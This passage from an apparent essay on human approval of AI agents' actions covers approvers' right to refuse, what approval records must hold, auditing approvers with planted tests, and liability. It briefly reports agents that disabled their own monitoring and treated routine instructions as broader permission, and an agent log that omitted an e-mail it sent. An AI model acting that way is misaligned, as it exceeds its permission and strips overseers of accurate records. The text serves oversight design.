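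The nurse may usually carry on with the assignment while the committee considers it, presumably because patients can't wait for a committee. But she may not if the work would be criminal or unprofessional, or if she lacks the basic skills to do it without exposing patients to an unjustifiable risk. In those cases she has a duty to refuse as well as a right. An approver who can't read a command is in a similar position to a nurse without the basic skills. But most agents' actions, unlike patient care, can wait, so the action should normally stay blocked while somebody considers the approver's objection.

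The law protects a nurse who asks for a review more firmly than one who refuses to work while waiting for it. If the committee decides against her, her employer must consider that decision before disciplining her for the refusal. The Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct* (2026) bars employers from punishing a nurse for refusing to do something that would break the nursing rules, but she has to give this reason when she refuses. Safe harbor doesn't apply to employers with fewer than eight nurses (Physicians Practice, 2026), and many companies that use agents will have only one or two approvers. A small company could ask an outside expert to settle disputes.

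Approvers need protection even when they turn out to be wrong. With a threshold of 0.2%, most justified refusals will be of harmless actions. If the company counts these refusals against the administrator, she'll learn to refuse only when she is certain, and will approve many actions that she ought to stop.

Many industrial companies give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without first asking a manager. Since 2013, US rules have required it on offshore oil and gas facilities, where the person in charge decides when work can resume. The right helps only if workers use it. Companies on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work policies before the 2010 blowout, but federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work despite several warnings as a contributing cause.

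People are more likely to use such a right if stopping has no bad consequences for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful oversight and removing targets that discourage it. The shop should therefore leave approvals per hour out of the administrator's appraisal, and out of her manager's, since a manager with a target will pass the pressure on. Managers should thank people for reasonable refusals, including those that turn out to be unnecessary.

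### "It has to run before five"

At 4:30 on the last day of the month, the employee's manager tells the administrator that the test-accounts clean-up must run before the sales report goes out at five. The administrator runs the count, gets 252 and finds the real customers among them. She now has a duty to refuse the deletion. But the deadline applies only to the report, and she can filter the dummy accounts out of the report in a few minutes, so the manager will have correct figures by five.

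Suppose instead that he asks at 4:58 and she has no time to run the count. She has no evidence that the command is harmful, but she still has to refuse because she can't do the checks that a permanent deletion requires. The report can go out late, or with a note that it may include some test accounts.

The manager might offer to take responsibility, but that doesn't change what the command will do to the 212 customers. If the shop has given him the authority to accept such a loss, and he understands the count, he can approve the deletion in his own name, but the administrator shouldn't add her name. If he lacks that authority, his offer gives her no reason to change her decision.

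It would be different if the deletion itself had a deadline. The shop might be legally required to erase one customer's data by midnight, and the agent might propose a command that would also erase 30 other people's data. The administrator should narrow the command to that one customer and check it. If she can't do this in time, she should escalate to whoever is on duty for legal matters, because both refusing and approving could do harm.

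### What refusal costs

Approvers can refuse far more legitimate requests than unsafe ones. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if one request in 1,000 were unsafe, approvers would refuse about 187 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they stopped. If each mistaken refusal cost $200, the total would be about $37,000, which would be worth paying to prevent a $100,000 loss but not a $10,000 one.

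Both refusal rates would probably be lower in a queue where harmful requests are so rare. The calculation still shows why a company shouldn't judge approvers by how often they refuse, and why asking a question that takes two minutes to answer is often better than refusing.

Frequent refusals also lead people to avoid the gate. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks, and an employee whose agent is often blocked has a reason to do the same, or to use an agent that his employer doesn't know about. The company can prevent some of this by enforcing the gate in software that employees can't change. It should also tell employees what would make a refused request acceptable, so that they have less reason to bypass the approver.

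Approvers may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. An approver who objects to gambling, for instance, might be asked to release an agent's advertisements for a betting company. Pharmacists have had bitter disputes over refusals of this kind. In 2002, a Wisconsin pharmacist named Neil Noesen refused on religious grounds to refill a student's prescription for contraceptives or to transfer it to another pharmacy. The state's pharmacy board disciplined him, and an appeals court upheld the discipline. Washington State requires pharmacies to supply lawful medicines but lets an individual pharmacist with a religious objection step aside if a colleague fills the prescription. A federal appeals court upheld this compromise in 2015.

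A similar compromise would suit approvers. Someone with a personal objection to a type of action should tell the company in advance where possible, and pass any request for it to another approver straight away. She should also say that her reason is personal, so that nobody mistakes the refusal for a warning about the action. She shouldn't let the request expire or invent a technical fault.

It isn't always clear whether an objection is a matter of conscience or of harm. If an agent proposes to send lawful but frightening letters to people who are behind on their payments, one approver may find the letters merely distasteful while another thinks they will harm the recipients. An approver who believes an action will hurt someone should escalate it on that ground, even if her colleagues think she is only being squeamish.

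## What the record of an approval must contain

A good record of an approval lets someone else work out, without the approver's help, what she knew and what she decided. Suppose the shop's approver says yes to "remove test accounts", and three months later one of the 212 customers asks where her account and old orders have gone. The approver may have left the company by then. The record should also show whether the approver overlooked the problem or the screen never showed it, because the shop would fix those two faults in different ways.

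### What existing rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates signatures on the electronic records it requires companies to keep, such as a drug manufacturer's production records. Its rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Any readable copy must show all three. The company must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can easily copy the signature onto a different record.

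An approver's attestation would state what her approval means, which a log entry that just reads "approved" leaves out. But the rule is written for signatures on a document that already exists, such as a drug manufacturer's record of what the staff made and how they tested it. An approver who clicks "yes" may be signing a three-word description. Her name, the time and the meaning of her approval would then reveal very little about what she approved, so the company also has to create a record of the action itself.

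European law deals more with logs than with signatures. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, but they don't have to include the reasons for their decisions.

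The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets the same minimum for the systems' providers. None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

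An agent that tidies a shop's customer database probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop must decide for itself what to keep. Six months may also be too short, because a customer who only buys presents in December might not notice for eleven months that her account is gone.

### The record, filled in twice

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the company's policy applied. They propose storing the evidence the reviewer saw, her identity and credentials, the policy version and the times. They would also record the version of the display software, so that someone can later reconstruct the screen she saw. AWS recommends logging when the approver received the request, when she answered, and her rationale.

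The table compares two records from the shop. With the bare click, the administrator approves the agent's original request, which she would have refused if she had gathered the evidence for a full record. The full record therefore covers the agent's later proposal to delete only the 40 accounts on the developers' list. She phoned the developers before deciding.

| Field | Bare click | Full record |
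|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Remove test accounts" | Permanently delete 39 accounts, by account number (list attached) |
| What the screen showed | Blank | Saved copy: the employee's instruction, the agent's command, and the 40 account numbers with the payments from each |
| Evidence consulted | Blank | My own query at 14:02: all 40 are on the developers' list and none has ever made a real payment. Phone call to the developers at 14:05: they still use account 1187 to monitor the checkout |
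| Decision | Approved | Approved with one change: account 1187 stays |
| Meaning of the approval | Blank | I checked this action and answer for my judgement |
| Reason | Blank | The dummy accounts distort the sales report, and nobody needs the other 39 |
| Scope | Blank | These 39 accounts, once |
| Expiry | Blank | 16:00 today, or sooner if any of the 39 makes a real payment |
| Approver | "admin" | Helen Marsh, database administrator, using her own login |
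| Time | 30 November, 14:00 | 30 November: request received 13:58, approved 14:11 |

The click alone doesn't show who approved the deletion, since several people may share the "admin" login. The FDA's rule avoids this problem by requiring each signature to be unique to one person.

The record needs separate fields for the exact action and the screen the approver saw, because the two can differ. If the command would delete 252 accounts but the saved screen shows only "remove test accounts", a later reader can see that the approver was not given the number. If the screen showed 252 next to the developers' list of 40 accounts, the approver has more to explain because the mismatch was visible.

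### What software can fill in and what it can't

Software can record the command, the screen, the decision, the times and the approver's login more accurately than a person could. The FDA's rule requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, and later changes may not obscure previously recorded information. If the administrator realises at 15:00 that she gave the wrong reason, she can add a correction, but the original must stay readable.

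The agent shouldn't keep this record itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three e-mails, but the e-mail gateway recorded four. Someone reading only the agent's log could not tell that an e-mail was missing.

The agent shouldn't write the text that the approver confirms, because the text may be misleading, and even an exact record of it would then be misleading too. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a separate program builds the confirmation from the proposed action and the current data.

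Only the approver can fill in what she looked at elsewhere, what she concluded from it and why she decided as she did. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a saved record can't recover evidence from outside it. The administrator's phone call is the reason account 1187 was kept, but it would be lost if she didn't write it down.

If an AI model drafts the approver's reason, a stranger reading the record can't tell whether she thought of it herself or just accepted it. Companies will be tempted to use these drafts anyway, since they would probably read better than what she would write. Software can more safely suggest the scope and expiry, as long as the defaults are narrow and she can change them.

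### What an approval covers and when it lapses

An approval should cover a stated action for a stated time and lapse if the action changes. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Electronic payments already work this way. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK's version of an EU rule, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that for a batch of payments, authentication must be specific to the total amount and to the individual payees. If it covered only the total, a thief could redirect the money without changing the sum. An approval to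 delete "39 accounts" has the same weakness, because it would also cover a command that deletes the accounts of 39 real customers.

The approval therefore has to identify each account. Software can compare long lists using a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, which in practice changes if anything in the file changes. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the record contains a hash of whatever the reviewer approved, and the program that carries out the action checks that hash before acting. If the reviewer edits the proposal, as the administrator did by keeping account 1187, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run.

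This check is useless if the agent can run the command without going through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this can happen when the agent holds the login for an action that a person reviews elsewhere. In their design, only the checking program has that login. They tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 traces of past code reviews, translations and writing assistance. The test shows that such records are feasible, but not that they prevent harm in a working company.

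It is harder to decide how broad the scope should be. *Authorization Closure Graph* limits each confirmation to one execution of one unchanged action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that several tool calls may carry out a single decision, so the agent should need new approval only when it goes beyond that decision's scope. That would avoid many pointless prompts. If the administrator has approved the removal of 39 listed accounts, it hardly matters whether the agent deletes them all at once or in four batches.

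If an approval covers a decision rather than one exact command, a program has to judge whether each new command stays within that decision, which is much harder than comparing two hashes. Approving only the exact command seems right for permanent deletions and payments. A wider scope suits work like reorganising a folder of drafts, where a misjudgement would be easy to correct.

An unchanged action can also become wrong while it waits. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined automated verdicts in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run. When the researchers replayed the checks after the same shift in time, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system. These weren't human approvals, so the percentages don't apply to them, but the wide range is a good argument against using one expiry time for everything.

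In the shop, an approval for a fixed list of 39 old dummy accounts should be safe for a few hours. The software can also repeat the payment query just before the deletion. If any of the accounts has made a real payment since the approval, the software should not run the deletion and should return the request to the administrator.

AWS advises limiting each standing approval, such as "always allow", to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. Riskier actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. When Bindschaedler and colleagues' system reuses an earlier decision, it writes a new record that points back to the original. Without that link, someone reading the log might think the administrator had examined 300 actions when she had examined one.

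### What record-keeping costs

Required reasons, like attestations, become less meaningful with repetition, and a log full of pasted reasons looks more reassuring than it should. A better form includes a question whose answer changes with each request, such as "How many accounts will this delete, and how did you count them?" A determined approver can still paste an old answer, but it will often be visibly wrong.

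Detailed records can also expose customers. If the log included the administrator's query results for the original request, anyone with access to it could read the e-mail addresses of 212 real people. If the shop deletes an account because a customer has a legal right to have her data erased, the record of the deletion might preserve that data. The shop can reduce this risk by recording account numbers instead of addresses, and by storing screen copies separately with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. But once it deletes a screen copy, a stranger can no longer see what the approver saw.

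*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", with different views for different people. An affected customer would see only the action that involved her, the claimed basis for it, who was responsible and what remedy she has. An auditor would also see policy versions and overrides.

The records also expose staff. The exact time of each decision reveals when the administrator took a break and whether she slowed down after lunch. Before collecting this information, the company should tell her who can see it and whether anyone will use it to judge her work.

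Writing records also takes time away from checking. In the earlier example, the administrator had 192 minutes a day for checking and could handle 26 requests. If a full record takes two minutes to write, records for all 26 requests would take 52 minutes, more than a quarter of her checking time. Full records for only the three permanent deletions would take six minutes.

### A short record and a full one

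A short record is enough for ordinary actions, and software can fill in everything except the decision. The record would contain the exact action, a copy of the approver's screen, the decision, her name and the times. The approval would cover "this action, once" and expire after an hour unless she chose otherwise. It should be worded modestly, such as "I looked at this and accept it", because the record contains no evidence that she did more.

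A full record adds to the short one the evidence the approver consulted, her reason, a scope and expiry that she has confirmed herself, and the stronger attestation. The company should require a full record when an action is hard to undo and could do serious harm. A routine e-mail doesn't justify one because too little is at stake, even though the e-mail can't be taken back. If the stakes are high but the company can reverse the action, such as putting a new version of the website live, the short record could have an extra line where the approver explains how she confirmed that the undo works.

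Signing requirements can also differ between short and full records. The FDA's rule requires at least two components, such as a user name and password, for the first signature in a continuous session, but lets the signer use one for later signatures. A company could allow this shortcut for short records and require both components every time for full ones. The administrator would then have to sign in again before approving a permanent deletion, even if she had just approved forty ordinary requests with a click.

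## How compliance could be audited

An approver can fill in every field of a record without checking anything. The shop's administrator could write "all 40 are on the developers' list" without opening the list, and the record would look the same as if she had. An auditor checking whether approvers follow the code therefore needs evidence from a source other than the approvers.

### What a signature proves

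Financial auditors have long had to work out whether a manager who signed off a payment actually checked it. A 2004 auditing standard published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, and since replaced, gives the example of a voucher package, the bundle of papers behind a payment. A signature on the package doesn't necessarily mean that the signer reviewed it carefully, or at all. If the signature isn't persuasive enough evidence, the auditor should repeat the check, for instance by going through the prices and additions. The auditor might also ask the signer what he looks for and how many errors he has found. If he has signed 3,000 packages and never found an error, his colleagues may have prepared them very carefully, or he may not be checking them.

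The standard now in force is *AS 2201*, from the PCAOB, the board that regulates the auditors of American listed companies. It ranks four ways to test whether a check works. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the check, watching them do it, inspecting documents, and repeating the check. Asking alone isn't enough. Inspecting an approval record, even a complete one, gives weaker evidence than repeating the approver's check.

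The PCAOB also distinguishes between whether a check would work if competent people carried it out as designed and whether they do carry it out that way. A check would fail the first test if the screen never showed the 252 accounts, and the second if the approver didn't read the number.

An auditor of approvals can study the software's logs, plant tests, review a sample of approvals again, and inspect what the deployer does.

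### Time and approval rates

Logs are the cheapest evidence, because the approval software already records how long each request was open and what the approver decided.

In 2023, journalists at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used such figures to investigate the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents and former employees, a Cigna program flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor alone rejected 121,000.

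Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans later sued, arguing that the company had failed to review claims properly.

These doctors were signing refusals, whereas an approver's signature lets an action go ahead, but in both cases other people take the signature to mean that a qualified person has used their judgement. If the figures are right, the doctors can't have used theirs on most of these claims, since nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

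Logs are a good way to detect approvals given without reading. If a command takes 15 seconds to read, an approver who answers in two hasn't read it. But a long response time proves little, because she may have been away from her desk. The average can also mislead. If she approves 99 requests in two seconds each and leaves one open over a half-hour break, her average is about 20 seconds, which looks acceptable, but her median is two seconds.

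IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Either pattern is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" approvers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This works if most approvers are careful. If nine out of ten click within four seconds and the tenth takes three minutes to run a query, the analysis will flag the only approver who is checking properly. The auditor should therefore first find out how long a proper check takes, and compare each approver's time with that.

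Requests for more information are a more useful measure because they take some effort. The log can show whether the administrator opened the list of accounts, ran a query or sent a question back. Auditors can also compare how she handles different kinds of request. If she spends four seconds approving the renaming of a draft and the same time approving the deletion of customer records, she isn't adjusting her checks to the stakes.

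Even detailed logs record only what people did on the screen. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the logs of a New York health system to study how 75 health professionals handled AI-drafted replies to patients. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and the drafts cut the time to reply by about 7%. Measures like these can't show whether anyone noticed a medical error in a draft. To find that out, an auditor needs cases where the right answer is already known.

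### Planted tests

Airports test their screeners every day by projecting fake threats onto X-ray images of real bags. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, managers at American airports review the results monthly, and a screener who identifies less than a target percentage of the threats has to take more training.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, also uses the results to improve the tests. If nearly everyone spots a picture, the agency might replace it with a harder one. If screeners often miss a picture, staff may check whether it is unrealistically difficult.

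An auditor could test an approver in much the same way, by planting a request that seems to come from an employee's agent. The request might say "archive inactive accounts", while its command would also archive customers who ordered last week. If the approver counts the recent customers the command would affect, she has to find them, or checking would count against her. The command therefore has to be real, and the software has to refuse to run it even if she approves it. Running the test on a copy of the database is safer still, because a mistake would not archive real customers.

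The auditor also has to brief the employee whose agent supposedly made the request. Otherwise the administrator might phone him and learn that he never asked for it. Soon after she decides, the software should tell her that the request was a test and what the fault was.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers in effect gave each person one planted test. That was enough to estimate the group's catch rate, but one test provides very little evidence about an individual.

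Suppose the shop wants to show that its administrator catches at least 90% of harmful requests of a certain kind. If her true catch rate were exactly 90%, she would catch *n* planted tests in a row with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For 29 tests this is 4.7%. So if she catches all 29, the shop can say with 95% confidence that her catch rate is at least 90%. To show a catch rate of at least 95% in the same way, she has to catch 59 in a row. If she misses one or two, she needs more tests:

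| Tests missed | Tests needed to show at least 90% | Tests needed to show at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting, because testing until the results look good will eventually produce a good result even for a mediocre approver.

Good approvers will often fall short of this standard. An administrator who catches 95% of harmful requests has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, and even one who catches 99% has only a 75% chance. A single miss therefore means only that the shop hasn't yet shown that her catch rate is above 90%, not that the rate is below 90%.

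Finding a very poor approver takes far fewer tests. Someone with a 90% catch rate would miss three or more of five tests less than 1% of the time, while someone who did as badly as Anthropic's testers would miss that many 98% of the time. The PCAOB similarly notes that concluding a check isn't working generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. A company that can run only five tests per approver should still run them, as long as it doesn't treat five catches as proof of competence.

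People who screen cervical slides take a yearly exam that has this weakness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), they must score at least 90% on a set of ten slides. If all slides counted equally, a screener who judged only 80% of such slides correctly would have a 38% chance of passing. Those who fail take a second test within 45 days of the laboratory learning of the result. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain them and have someone re-examine all their gynaecological slides until they pass a 20-slide test. The re-examination protects patients while the screener's ability is in doubt. A company could likewise have a second person confirm an approver's decisions after several missed tests. Unlike with a planted test, people know when they are taking an exam, so it measures how well they can do when they try, which may be much better than their usual work.

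Planted tests also change what they measure. If one request in 1,000 is really harmful and the auditor makes one in 50 a test, about 95% of the harmful requests the administrator sees will be tests. Seeing harmful requests so often will probably keep her more alert, which is a good reason to plant tests. But her catch rate then applies only while the tests continue, and only to the kinds of harm the auditor thought of.

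An approver could pass every test by refusing everything, so the auditor should also plant some legitimate requests that look alarming, such as one to delete a large folder of temporary files.

### Reviewing a sample again

American laboratories re-examine 10% of their negative cervical slides, chosen at random but with some required to come from patients at higher risk of cancer. New York's rules, from the Wadsworth Center (2016), apply the 10% to each screener separately and require laboratories to keep the results for state inspectors. The re-examined slides also count towards the reviewer's workload limit, so a laboratory can't assign them to someone who has already read 100 slides that day.

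The auditor would draw a random sample of approved requests and give them to another qualified person, along with the information available at the time. This second reviewer would decide without knowing the first decision. Slide re-examination doesn't fully achieve this, because someone who looks only at negative cases knows that a colleague found nothing. The auditor can avoid the problem by mixing in requests that the first approver refused, and can add a few with planted faults to check whether the second reviewer is paying attention.

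This method repeats the check, so it provides the kind of evidence the PCAOB considers strongest about each approval in the sample. But the sample will usually contain no harmful approvals. If five of an approver's 5,000 approvals are harmful, there is a 59% chance that a 10% sample contains none of them. The auditor would have to sample about 45% of the approvals to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful approval.

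A clean result is therefore weak evidence. Even if a second reviewer who never misses a fault finds none in the 500 sampled approvals, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than 29 of the 5,000 were harmful. Rechecking the 500 would also take about 62 hours, at the average of 7.4 minutes the administrator spends on each request in the workload example.

Re-review is much better at finding common faults. If the administrator skips the count for one approval in ten, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one such case. The second reviewer might also find that she entered the wrong number of accounts or pasted in last week's reason. Even if these faults harmed no one, they show how she works.

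For rare harms, the auditor can concentrate on the riskiest approvals, such as permanent deletions. Another option is to have a program screen every approval and a person check those it flags. Suppose the program recognises 80% of harmful approvals and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 5,000 approvals, five of them harmful, it would flag about 104, including four of the harmful ones. A person could check those 104 in about a fifth of the time that the random sample takes, and would find eight times as many harmful approvals. But if the same program had already cleared these requests before they reached the approver, it would probably miss the same faults again, so the auditor should use a different one, ideally with access to the outcome of each action. A small random sample is still worth keeping, to find kinds of fault that the program doesn't recognise.

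Complaints and appeals also get decisions reviewed a second time. In a ProPublica follow-up on Cigna, the chair of a congressional committee noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. These refusals were made through a different process from the batch rejections. The 80% is also a poor estimate of the error rate for all refusals, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Complaints are an even less complete record of agents' mistakes, because a customer whose account has disappeared may not notice for months.

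### Inspecting the deployer

Auditors who look only at approvers will blame them for conditions that somebody else created. At Cigna, doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. Without the scorecards, an auditor might conclude from the 1.2 seconds spent on each case on average that the doctors were careless, and not ask what the company was encouraging them to do.

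A good first step is what financial auditors call a *walkthrough*. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, questioning staff at each important step and using the same documents and software they use. In the shop, the auditor could follow one deletion from the employee's instruction, through the agent's proposal, the rule that referred it and the administrator's screen, to the database's own log. At the screen, the auditor should try to answer the six questions about the action. If a competent auditor with plenty of time can't find out how many accounts the command will delete, nobody should blame the administrator for not knowing.

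The auditor can then compare the database's log with the approval records. If the log contains 400 permanent deletions and the shop has approvals for only 391, nine bypassed the approval step. Reviewing the administrator's decisions would not reveal these deletions, because she never saw them.

To check staffing and queue length, an auditor needs to know the approver's limit in minutes and how many minutes of work arrived each day. The auditor also needs to know how often the queue exceeded the limit and what happened when it did. For example, the software may have held requests back, or the administrator may have cleared 300 minutes of work in 192 minutes.

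How an organization treats refusals is harder to audit. The auditor should check whether each action refused in the past year ran later anyway and, if so, who allowed it and what had changed. Appraisals and bonus decisions may show whether refusing cost anyone money. But a manager who punishes refusals will seldom write it down, and an organization with one administrator may have too few serious refusals to show a pattern. Private interviews with approvers, including some who have left, are probably the best evidence, although interviews are the weakest kind for most other purposes.

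Mitchell and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise fatigue, and IMDA wants them to learn about common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. Attendance lists show only who attended the training. An auditor would learn more by planting a request based on an outdated policy a month after the course and checking whether overseers notice the problem.

This kind of inspection fails when the company prepares for it, for example by hiring temporary approvers for the week of the visit. Daily figures for the whole year are harder to manipulate. The auditor should also check what the company did about the previous audit. GAO found that the TSA used its undercover tests to produce recommendations every six months, but neither required airports to act on them nor tracked whether they did.

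### When staff recognise the tests

In its undercover tests, the TSA sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff ran most of these tests. In 2015, the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests weren't staying secret. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials said they had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognise. One smaller airport used new employees, the National Guard and the FBI as testers.

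An approver might recognise a planted test because it always arrives on a Monday, or because the supposed sender never uses an agent. Approvers may also warn each other about tests. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing, amount and kind of testing from year to year so that it stays unpredictable. For planted tests, the auditor can copy the form of real requests and base the faults on real incidents. An outsider could also repeat some of the tests, as the TSA had done, to find out whether the usual ones have leaked.

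Recognizing tests does the most damage when an approver checks them carefully and other requests carelessly. If she only suspects that any request might be a test, and so checks them all carefully, the tests are working. Even then, she might refuse a request from an agent that is under attack, assume it was a test, and not report it. Telling her about each test right after her decision prevents this, because if she hears nothing, she knows the request was real.

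Tests can also stop without anyone noticing. When some airports installed new X-ray machines, software problems kept the false threat images switched off for a long time. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from these images, and the TSA had no regular way to find out which results were missing. A company should therefore count how many tests each approver received as well as how many she caught.

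### Targets and surveillance

Approvers will try to do well on whatever the company measures. If the shop sets a minimum of 30 seconds per request, the administrator can click after 31 without reading more. If it expects her to refuse 3% of requests, she can refuse harmless ones at the end of the month. Logs are especially easy to game because she decides how long to wait and what to click. They are better used for choosing which approvals to review again than for appraising approvers. A planted test is harder to game, since the easiest way to catch a well-made one is to check the request.

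These audit methods are also surveillance, and planted tests involve deceiving employees as well. An approver who feels her employer is trying to trick her may become defensive and refuse anything unusual. Before approvers take the job, the company should tell them that it uses planted tests and what the results can lead to, but it doesn't need to say when the tests will come. Tests are in one way less intrusive than logs, because 29 tests a year examine 29 decisions, while a log covers every minute of an approver's working day. For most purposes, the auditor could report results for the whole team and name individuals only when they need help or when customers are at risk.

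An approver may accept an audit more readily if it also examines her employer. She should be able to see the findings on staffing and queue length, which she may need if she asks for a smaller workload.

### When reviewers disagree about risk

Re-review assumes that the second reviewer is right when the two disagree. The three reviewers that Turan simulated agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 actions by risk, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The measure corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

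*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average share of pairs of reviewers who give an action the same label. Chance agreement is the share expected if reviewers assigned labels at random, in the same overall proportions. For example, if chance agreement were 40%, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs of reviewers agreed about 71% of the time.

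When Turan compared the reviewers in pairs, the cautious reviewer and the one who was strict about compliance agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47).

This could badly distort an audit. If the cautious reviewer, who called 45 actions safe, audited the pragmatic one, who called 87 safe, she would object to at least 42 of the 87, almost half. Her report would suggest negligence, even though the two might understand every action equally well and differ only in how much risk they accept. They would disagree less on routine requests than on Turan's hard cases.

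The company can reduce the problem by asking the second reviewer questions of fact. Two people should agree on whether a command to delete old accounts matches 39 of them and whether the approver counted them, even if they disagree about whether the deletion is too risky. For questions of judgement, the auditor can use two independent reviewers and count an approval as a mistake only if both object. If they disagree, the company may need to write down more clearly how much risk it accepts. Planted tests should use only faults that several experts agreed on beforehand.

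### Who should audit

The approver's manager is a poor choice of auditor, since he may want the queue cleared. The PCAOB's 2004 standard advised financial auditors not to rely on a company's self-assessment when the people who perform a check also assess it. It also listed signs of objectivity in a company's own testers, such as direct access to the board and rules against testing a department where they recently worked or will soon work. The PCAOB still tells auditors not to use the work of people whose objectivity or competence is low, even if the other is high.

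In a large company, the internal audit department could do most of this work, with help from someone who can read the agents' commands. An outside auditor should repeat some of it periodically, as the TSA's contractor did. The company that sells the agent or its automated reviewer can supply logs and the software for planting tests, but it shouldn't be the only judge of the results, because it has an interest in how they reflect on its product and on the people who compete with it for the same work.

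Singapore's non-binding framework recommends that organisations regularly audit human oversight. The methods it lists are tracking rejection rates and response times and looking for outliers. A company could follow that advice and still not know what share of harmful requests its approvers catch. Planting harmful test requests among the real ones would let it estimate that share.

The online shop has no audit department and only one administrator, so it could hire an outside database consultant for two days every quarter. The consultant would plant seven or eight tests during the quarter, or about 29 a year. They would also compare the database's log with the approval records and review 15 of the riskiest approvals again, which would take five hours at 20 minutes each. If the owner who pays the consultant is also the manager who wants the sales report by five o'clock, the consultant should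 send the findings to the administrator as well.

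## Who answers when an approved action does harm

Suppose someone approves "remove test accounts", but the command deletes 252 accounts, including 212 that belong to real customers, and the shop can't restore all of the customers' accounts. Someone has to explain what happened, someone has to compensate the customers, and someone may deserve punishment, but these can be different people. The approver can best explain why she said yes, but she probably can't afford to compensate 212 customers. Whether she deserves punishment depends on the conditions she worked under.

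### The case for personal duties

An American pharmacist who knowingly fills invalid prescriptions can lose her licence, even if her employer pressed her to hurry. Approvers could be in the same position if a professional body had the power to suspend or expel them.

The threat of losing a licence also protects its holder. A pharmacist can tell her manager that she won't risk her licence for him, and he can't remove the risk by offering to take the blame. A fine on the company gives her no such argument, and a large company may treat it as an ordinary expense.

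The approver is often the only person who sees a particular request before it runs. The developer and the deployer made their choices months earlier, for thousands of requests at once. A licence also follows the person, so an approver who lost hers for approving requests without reading them couldn't do the same at another company a month later.

Knowing about a risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people check. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. The survey found that 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found far more security flaws when someone told them to look. But nobody threatened those reviewers with losing their jobs, so the result supports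 giving people a duty to check more than punishing them when they don't.

Punishment could also do harm, because a frightened approver may refuse almost everything or hide a mistake that her colleagues could have learned from. Pharmacists have years of training, access to the patient's record, and a legal monopoly that stops their employer from replacing them with somebody more compliant. Approvers lack these advantages, and a company can replace a stubborn one with anyone who has access to the system.

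### The moral crumple zone

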